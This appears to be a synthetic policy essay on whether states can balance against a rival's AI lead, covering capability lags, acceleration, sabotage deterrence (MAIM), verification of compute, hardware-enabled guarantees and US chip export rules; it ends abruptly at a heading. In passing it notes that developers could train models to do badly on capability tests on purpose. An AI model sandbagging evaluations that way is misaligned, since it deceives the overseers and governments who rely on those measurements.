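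Nuclear weapons may matter more than any of these factors. Christensen and Snyder thought such weapons could make each great power too dangerous to conquer, as in the late 1880s, when Germany attacked nobody because every opponent looked too strong even without allies. If so, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could wait longer to balance than France could in 1938, unless AI helped the leading state find or disable its rival's nuclear weapons.

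## Can states balance in time against a fast-growing AI lead?

To balance against an AI leader, a state has to notice the lead, decide how to respond, and then build or buy something that offsets it. If those steps take N, D and B months, and the lead becomes decisive after T months, balancing succeeds only if N + D + B is less than T. Germany and the Soviet Union each needed about four years to match a rival's weapon, and they had that long because neither rival's lead became decisive first.

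T is by far the hardest of these to estimate. Analysts usually express an AI lead as a lag, meaning the time since the leader was where the follower is today. The faster the leader is improving, the more a given lag matters. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of L months puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/*d*). For example, a three-month lag would be a 1.19-fold gap if capability doubled once a year, but a 2.8-fold gap if it doubled every two months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models 4.4 months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the gap is 1.74-fold.

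If leader and follower improve at the same steady pace, the gap stays the same size. It keeps widening only if the leader improves faster. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *a* months and the follower's every *b* months, today's gap is G, and the lead becomes decisive when the gap reaches K. Then:

T = log₂(K/G) ÷ (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

Nobody knows the value of K, and it may differ between pairs of states. The table uses two guesses for K, a tenfold and a hundredfold gap. In both cases, the follower starts behind by a factor of 1.19 and doubles its capability once a year. All the numbers are illustrative.

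| Leader's capability doubles every | Months until a tenfold gap | Months until a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 37 | 77 |
| 4 months | 18 | 38 |
| 2 months | 7 | 15 |

A government that took three months to notice, six to decide and 24 to build would finish just before a tenfold gap opened in the top row, but far too late in the bottom row. When the leader is very fast, having underestimated K helps little, because a threshold ten times higher adds only eight months. The follower's pace matters more. If the leader doubled every two months and the follower every two and a half, the tenfold gap would take 31 months to open instead of seven.

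### What takes the time

Governments can decide quickly once a threat is undeniable. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence sixteen days after German troops entered Prague in March 1939. Building the capability to counter a threat usually takes much longer, depending on what a country already has.

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. That was exceptionally fast. The company bought its chips from an established supplier, put them in a disused factory and ran mobile gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. A large data centre on open land more often takes two or three years, and the grid connection can take longer than the building. A country that wants to make its own chips must wait even longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and started volume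 production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and could buy all the machines. A country that can't buy the machines has to develop them. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, delivered prototypes of them in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until 2019.

In the middle row of the table, a tenfold gap opens after eighteen months. A government that spends nine months noticing and deciding has nine left, which is enough to fill an existing building with chips if someone will sell them, but not to build a data centre from nothing, let alone a chip factory. A middle power would therefore have to start building before it could tell whether it needed to. An alliance helps if one member has spare chips or electricity, but signing a treaty doesn't speed up the delivery of electrical transformers.

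### How far behind are the followers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, but the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Earlier models show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

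These figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. But China can't be further behind the public frontier than its best open-weight model is, so its lag on this index is at most 93 days. China may be further behind the models that American companies have not released, as Raschka acknowledges.

Other tests show longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. In Z.ai's own results, however, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

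The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that two closed American models had made in April 2026. Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's range, which might be an early sign of that, though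 Barry and AISI used different tests.

### Is the leader speeding up?

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for thirteen of its models, tested on samples of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

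That does not mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on this measure, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and was much better. The progress came mostly from later stages of training, which the measure leaves out. OpenAI's sample of code was also small.

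Another explanation for the sudden drop is fairly mundane. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. That kind of catch-up would be fast but happen only once.

Broader measures have risen more steadily. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. METR noted on 5 December that this index and another do not show the 2026 break, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

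In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024 and Anthropic did the same in late 2025, and asks whether both speed-ups came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, other companies can make the same jump when they learn the method.

A leader would be harder to catch if its speed-up came from AI doing the research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed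 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to step in at least once, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more compute, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises forecasts of runaway progress more broadly. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam finds that this is 133 times the length OpenAI observed in its own work, about twelve minutes. The twelve-minute figure and the 46% can both be right. An agent that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks saves a lot of labour, even if people can't rely on it to do them unsupervised.

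*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR study, adds that these research abilities are getting harder to measure. Rapid improvement leaves a state trying to balance with less time to respond, and harder measurement means it needs longer to notice the change.

Whether a fast-growing AI lead becomes a runaway depends on a loop that Davidson (2026) breaks into stages in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable model does more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed, and that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. But Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow the loop later, because researchers need chips to test ideas.

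On balance, there is good evidence that AI is speeding up work inside the leading companies, but only weak evidence that those companies are pulling away. If *a* had fallen sharply while *b* stayed the same, Chinese models should be falling further behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was only 64 days behind the public frontier.

The leaders could also slow down deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Such limits are meant for safety, but if only American companies observed them, they would give rivals more time to catch up.

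### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the view that it could the dominance doctrine. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do most or all AI research, so human researchers no longer limit the pace.
2. The company or state that gets there first improves faster than anyone else, and even a small head start grows.
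3. It uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences or huge swarms of drones.
4. It uses those weapons, or the threat of them, to stop every other AI programme, which makes its lead permanent.

In the timing model's terms, the doctrine predicts that *a* will shrink to weeks but *b* will not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the doctrine's best-known advocates, wrote in 2024 that after a rapid take-off "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. At the end of 2026 that has not happened, at least among models the public can use, though the later cycles have barely begun.

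Rivals have kept up partly by reading published papers, hiring one another's engineers and training their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a method known as distillation. Distillation works only if the leader sells access to its best model. A developer that kept a much stronger system in-house would block one of the main ways others catch up, so lags measured on public models may not show how far behind rivals would be in that case.

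Armies also take years to make use of a new technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) contrast Germany's success in copying the *Dreadnought* with China's difficulty in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. They argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy from stolen plans alone, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of designers and firms. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and the early aircraft had Russian engines.

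Complexity makes AI-designed weapons hard for rivals to copy, but it also slows the leader, which has to design, test and manufacture a weapon, then train people to use it. Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, found that adopting a major innovation depends on money and on how much an organisation has to change, and that being first does not guarantee using it best. The Royal Navy commissioned the first flat-decked aircraft carrier in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare by the Second World War.

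Those who think an AI lead could be decisive can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would do much of the designing and reorganising itself. That seems more plausible for software than for anything that needs a factory. A cyber weapon can be used as soon as it works, so the six- or seven-month lag in hacking is more worrying than a similar lag in missile design. Even so, an attacker who blacked out a country's power grid would not occupy its territory, and engineers could eventually restore the supply.

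Nuclear weapons raise the threshold much further, because a leading state that wanted to disarm China or Russia would have to be confident of destroying or stopping nearly all their warheads. Unless AI makes that possible, K and T are both far higher for a nuclear-armed state than for one with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. The states least able to build their own AI mostly have the least time as well, unless an ally protects them.

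But a leading state could dictate terms without conquest. If AI did most of the world's skilled work, that state could demand a great deal by threatening to cut off access to its AI, and nuclear weapons would be little help against that.

### Sabotage instead of balancing

If balancing takes too long, a state could try to slow the leader down instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and propose building a system of deterrence around it. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

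A state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or it might keep control and dominate everyone else. Other states may therefore prefer sabotage to waiting. They could start with covert operations that spoil a training run, and in the extreme they could bomb data centres. If every government knows its rivals will do this, none has much to gain from racing for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI superpowers are already in this position.

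In the timing model, sabotage is attractive because a state can prepare cyberattacks in advance, which cuts out most of B. That matters most when the leader is improving fastest. But the state still has to notice a dangerous project and decide to act. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments spell out beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow some transparency about what happens inside them. It also recommends that states strengthen their own economies, armies and chip supply rather than rely on sabotage alone.

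The most serious objection is that nobody can say at what point a government should act. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI companies are already gradually automating their research, and a training run for a dangerous model may look just like one for a commercial chatbot. A government that acts early is attacking a foreign company over a product, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late, especially if the leader is hiding its best work.

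Sabotage also tends to delay programmes rather than end them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly. An AI developer can keep copies of its models in several places, and its researchers would still know what they had learned after an attack. A delay could still help a rival that, for example, needs six more months to finish its own data centre.

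MAIM requires the weaker side to strike the stronger one and survive the response. China might manage that because it has nuclear weapons, but Brazil or Japan could hardly threaten American data centres. The leader could also use the same methods against anyone trying to catch up, and would probably have better AI for attacking and defending networks. As precedents for preventive action, Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the proposed attacker was much stronger than its target, and neither attack took place.

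The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading about when a government must act. Under mutual assured destruction, a government retaliates only after an attack that everyone can see. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), it may have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate. The country it hit might regard the bombing of a data centre as an act of war. American companies also operate data centres in allied countries, so those countries could become targets in a dispute they had no part in.

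## Can states balance against AI gains they cannot see?

A government that wants to match or sabotage an AI leader needs a fair idea of how strong the leader is. Some evidence is hard to hide, because chips come from a handful of suppliers, large data centres need large cooling systems, and anyone can test a released model. But a company can keep its best model, its training methods and its military work secret. A foreign government may therefore know roughly how much computing power a rival has and still be badly wrong about what the rival can do with it.

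### What outsiders can measure

Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data explains that the group works from the revenue Nvidia and AMD report and from estimates of average prices, and that the results are often quite uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

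Smuggling makes China's total AI compute especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows whether investigators detect a tenth of the smuggling or most of it. Customs records also hint at smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s would be only about 7% of the world's AI compute, so the uncertainty matters a lot for judging China's strength but not for deciding which country has more chips.

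Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate the site's power from the number and size of the fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database suggests that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives 170 megawatts (MW) for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so the real figure is probably between 120 and 240 MW. Some errors are larger, as when Epoch's analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, and the analysts often can't tell which company is using a site.

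Small data centres are much easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample, but no smaller ones. A 10 MW site can run about 10,000 H100s. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records could help, because data centres draw steady power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a government can seldom see another country's records.

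Released models are the easiest to examine, since any government can run its own tests. But the measured gap between models can vary by several months depending on the test. A developer could also train a model to do badly on these tests on purpose, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to rule that out.

### What stays inside companies

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its top model at the time. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. If a developer with full access to a model has trouble measuring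 the model's improvement, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to do better.

Model 2 was a smaller advance than the Mythos models had been earlier in the year, so a government that judged Anthropic's capabilities by Mythos 5 would not have been far wrong. But outsiders know this only because Anthropic told them, and the gaps may be larger elsewhere. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerous and growing gap between the power of AI and people's control over it.

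New training methods are even harder to detect because they require no new buildings or extra chips. For example, the sharp drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss began nine months before the company published the data. gw thinks public information largely explains the drop, but such clues are easier to piece together afterwards than at the time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Most companies therefore have good reason to keep such data private.

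Military work is probably the best hidden. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, for offensive cyber operations. A rival would learn from this that the work exists, but not how well it is going.

Estimates of these hidden AI gains have no known margin of error. Epoch can check some of its estimates of electrical power against permits and company statements, but a government that guesses at the capabilities of a rival's secret model may never find out how accurate its guess was.

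### The missile gap

A state that underestimates a rival's lead responds too late, as Britain did when it misjudged how fast the German air force would grow. Overestimating a lead, as the United States did in the late 1950s, makes a state spend money and alarm its rival to counter an advantage that doesn't exist.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach America, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within two or three years of deploying the first. By August 1960 they had lowered their forecasts but disagreed widely. The air force, which wanted more missiles of its own, expected the Soviet Union to have 200 by mid-1961, while the army and navy expected 50. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the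 first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had four missiles at its one operational base, while the United States had several dozen, with more on submarines.

The analysts had mostly estimated what Soviet factories could build. American spy planes had found very few missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the Soviets could still have been hiding a large force. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was producing missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960 and, as president, expanded missile production even after the new estimate. By then the United States was ahead, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

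A government can estimate from the chips in a rival's data centres how large a model the rival could train, but it cannot tell from them whether the rival has trained such a model or whether the model worked.

### When is it worth acting on a suspicion?

In an invented example, a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has a hidden lead. If the lead is real and the government does nothing, it will lose trade, security and influence worth $200 billion. A build-up would cost $20 billion and halve that loss. On average, the build-up would therefore save $30 billion (30% of $100 billion), which is more than it costs.

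| | The hidden lead is real | There is no hidden lead |
|---|---|---|
| Build up | 20 + 100 = 120 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 200 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 20 = 50 if the government builds up and 0.3 × 200 = 60 if it does nothing, so it should build up even though it thinks the lead probably isn't there. A needless build-up wastes 20, while failing to build up against a real lead adds 80 to the loss, so the two choices break even when the probability of a lead is 20%. More generally, if a build-up costs C and prevents a share *e* of a loss L, acting on suspicion is worthwhile when the probability of a hidden lead is above C/(*e*L).

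The result depends heavily on *e*, the share of the loss that a build-up would prevent. If *e* is only a twentieth, a small country's build-up would save 10 at a cost of 20, and the country shouldn't build even if it is certain the lead exists. It would do better to look for an ally or a cheaper kind of protection. A needless build-up may also provoke the rival into a real build-up. If that adds 30 to the government's losses, the break-even probability at the earlier value of *e* rises from 20% to about 38%, so a government that puts the probability of a lead at 30% should hold back.

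A search that finds nothing should lower suspicion much only if it would probably have found something. Suppose a government puts the probability that a rival has a secret lead at 30%. If that lead would need a huge data centre that satellites would spot nine times out of ten, finding nothing cuts the probability to about 4%. If it would depend on a new training method that spies would discover one time in ten, finding nothing cuts the probability only to about 28%. Searches can therefore reassure governments fairly well about secret hardware, but hardly at all about secret training methods.

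Governments also have options between building everything and building nothing. They can reserve land and a grid connection now, because these are slow to arrange and cheap compared with chips, and buy the chips only if the evidence becomes more worrying.

### Spies and inspectors

In the example, a government that could learn the truth before deciding would build only when the lead was real, which would lower its average cost from 50 to 0.3 × 120 = 36. Perfect intelligence would therefore be worth 14, but only if it came promptly. If waiting for it meant that a build-up prevented a quarter of the loss instead of half, the average cost would be 51, slightly worse than building at once.

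*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and careless employees, as highly feasible within a year. AI companies seem to be leaky, given how many people talked to Mills. Governments can also monitor power grids, though a determined state could generate its own power off the grid. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 130 MW, which some aircraft carrier reactors can produce. Middle powers with few spies can at least buy commercial satellite images, as Epoch does.

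Inspections could go further if the leader agreed to them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into three tasks: monitoring the chips that a country declares, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding any that it has hidden. They consider the first two feasible. Inspectors could watch the declared sites in person and by camera, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Tracking new chips is practical because inspectors would mainly need to watch ASML, TSMC and the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't realistic today.

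Verification is weakest at finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a building's design so that nobody can add a secret room. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small sites, which would make inspections less useful. As methods improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, so inspectors will have to look for ever smaller sites.

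The leader may also refuse inspections meant to reassure a rival, because an inspector who can see enough of a training run to judge it may learn how to copy it, which could help the rival catch up.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are a proposed way round this problem. The idea is to fit AI chips with devices that let a state prove certain facts about their use without revealing the rest. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design that would work like this:

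1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through this processor.
2. The guarantee processor records relevant facts about the work and signs them with a secret digital key.
3. Processors in different enclosures combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. The statement gives neither the exact amount nor the method.
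4. A foreign government checks the signature. If anyone has tried to open an enclosure, a sensor has erased its key, and that device can no longer sign anything.

With such chips, a leader could show roughly where its chips are, how much computation went into a model, or how the model scored on a test, without handing over the model. It could also make promises that are hard to break. The guarantee processor can block work that violates a rule, and the leader might agree to require signatures from several states for any rule change. If the chip also needs an update about every three months, its owner can't keep using old rules.

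*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies such guarantees to the balance of power. The simplest would be a cap on the computation that either side may use to train a model, with signed statements that neither has exceeded it. But methods would keep improving under the cap, and a state with more chips could improve its methods faster by using them to run AI researchers. A cap on the total number of chips in data centres would limit this, and governments could enforce it by tracking chips, without any new device. Capping the models' measured abilities would address the worry more directly, but only if developers couldn't train models to fail the tests.

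Other versions would give rivals some control. States could agree to share access to their leading models, or run all frontier development as a joint project. They could also give each bloc a veto, so that the other blocs' chips stop working unless it renews their licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. They compare the veto to a form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in which a lagging state can bargain for a slower pace without bombing anything.

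A leading state gives up a great deal under any of these guarantees and would prefer a narrower promise, such as not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain for it, but the technology may not be ready by then.

Much of this technology has not been built. Nobody has shown that an enclosure can resist a determined government with physical possession of the chip, and ordinary commercial security is not designed to. Rivals would also have to trust the design. The United States and China might each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed, but both countries would still have to trust the enclosure. Someone would also have to monitor the factories. If inspectors thoroughly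 tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

The millions of AI chips already in use have no guarantee processor, so states would have to register and track them until they became obsolete. A country that can make its own chips could later abandon the agreement by producing new ones without the processor. But that would take time, and other governments would be more likely to notice it than to notice a new training method.

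## How can an AI leader use access to chips and models to bind other states?

A state that can't match an AI leader can still buy its chips and use its models. This makes the buyer stronger but also gives the seller some power over it. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country has power over a trading partner because it could interrupt the trade, and that this power is greater the harder it would be for the partner to do without the trade.

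### How dependence grows

Dependence on an AI model tends to build gradually. A tax office might start by using a model to answer letters, then build software around it, and later stop hiring clerks for that work. By then, dropping the model would mean rebuilding the software and finding new clerks. When two American models went offline in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to trace every internal tool, agent and workflow that used them. The law firm also warned that a substitute might need to be checked again for compliance with regulations, security policies and promises to clients.

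Suppose a foreign model is worth P a month more to a country than the best substitute, switching to that substitute costs S, and the supplier withholds access for t months. The cutoff then costs the country S + P × t. If P were $1 billion, S were $3 billion and t were six, the total would be $9 billion. To avoid that loss, the government should accept a demand that would cost it $7 billion but not one that would cost $12 billion. P depends on what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium", which is how much better the leading models are than free or inexpensive ones.

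Cutting off a country's chip supply takes longer to have an effect. If relations worsen, a country that owns and runs its own chips keeps them, and the supplier can only refuse to send more. But if the world's computing power doubled every year, a country that received no new chips would have half its former share after one year and an eighth after three.

American chip controls mostly affect future deliveries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an unusually high risk that chips would end up elsewhere. Sellers with pending deals have 90 days to get the licences, while chips already running in Malaysia can keep running.

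A developer can cut off customers' online access to a model within hours. An American cloud company that runs a foreign data centre can cut off access to the chips there just as quickly by closing a customer's account, so who operates the chips can matter more to a buyer than where they are. Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested in 2025 that the government might approve chip exports more readily if American firms ran the data centres.

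### Three tiers of countries

The United States first tried to ration access worldwide with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework set up tiered access, giving different groups of countries different rights to buy chips or use models. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out the terms, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle tier at about 120 countries.

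| Countries | Advanced AI chips they could buy |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit |
| About 120 others, including India, Poland and Switzerland | A default national cap equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, with some exemptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

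The framework rewarded alignment with the United States by letting a middle-tier country get up to twice its cap if it gave the US government satisfactory security commitments. Approved companies from top-tier countries could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in top-tier countries. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It exempted published weights, which a licence could not have recalled.

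Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which Leicht thought would endanger joint European projects. The framework also ranked friendly governments in public, which is a poor way to win their support.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Leicht gives a more immediate motive, a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates that the rule would have prevented.

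On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models. So the administration was dropping limits on what friendly countries could buy from America while making it riskier for them to buy from China. Either step can increase a supplier's leverage over buyers, because P depends on the substitute as well as on the product.

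Leicht argues more broadly that most middle powers hardly reacted to the framework because they did not realise how much they would need American chips. That is overstated, since the European Commission publicly objected on the day the rule came out. But Leicht sensibly concludes that a government that underrates AI won't make large or lasting concessions to get it. The leader's leverage may therefore be weakest while buyers are still choosing a supplier, and grow once they notice how much they depend on it.

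### Selling complete systems

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited applications in April 2026 from groups of companies that could together supply five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. An American company had to lead each group, and American content would normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. A foreign company could provide the models or most of the hardware only in exceptional cases, and only for packages sold in its own country.

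One aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The rules therefore excluded consortium members from "countries of concern" such as China, and any package containing a Chinese open-weight model.

Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia chosen for what it now calls the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The consortia will get faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. The department announced the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil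 and three other countries on the same day, which made faster reviews more valuable to buyers there.

A country that bought all five layers from one consortium might find it hard to replace just one of them. But buyers can choose to buy only part of a package, and since 30 November companies have been able to apply for support for single deals. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most deals turn out to be of that kind, the programme will add little to the influence that ordinary American sales already bring.

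### Access to Mythos

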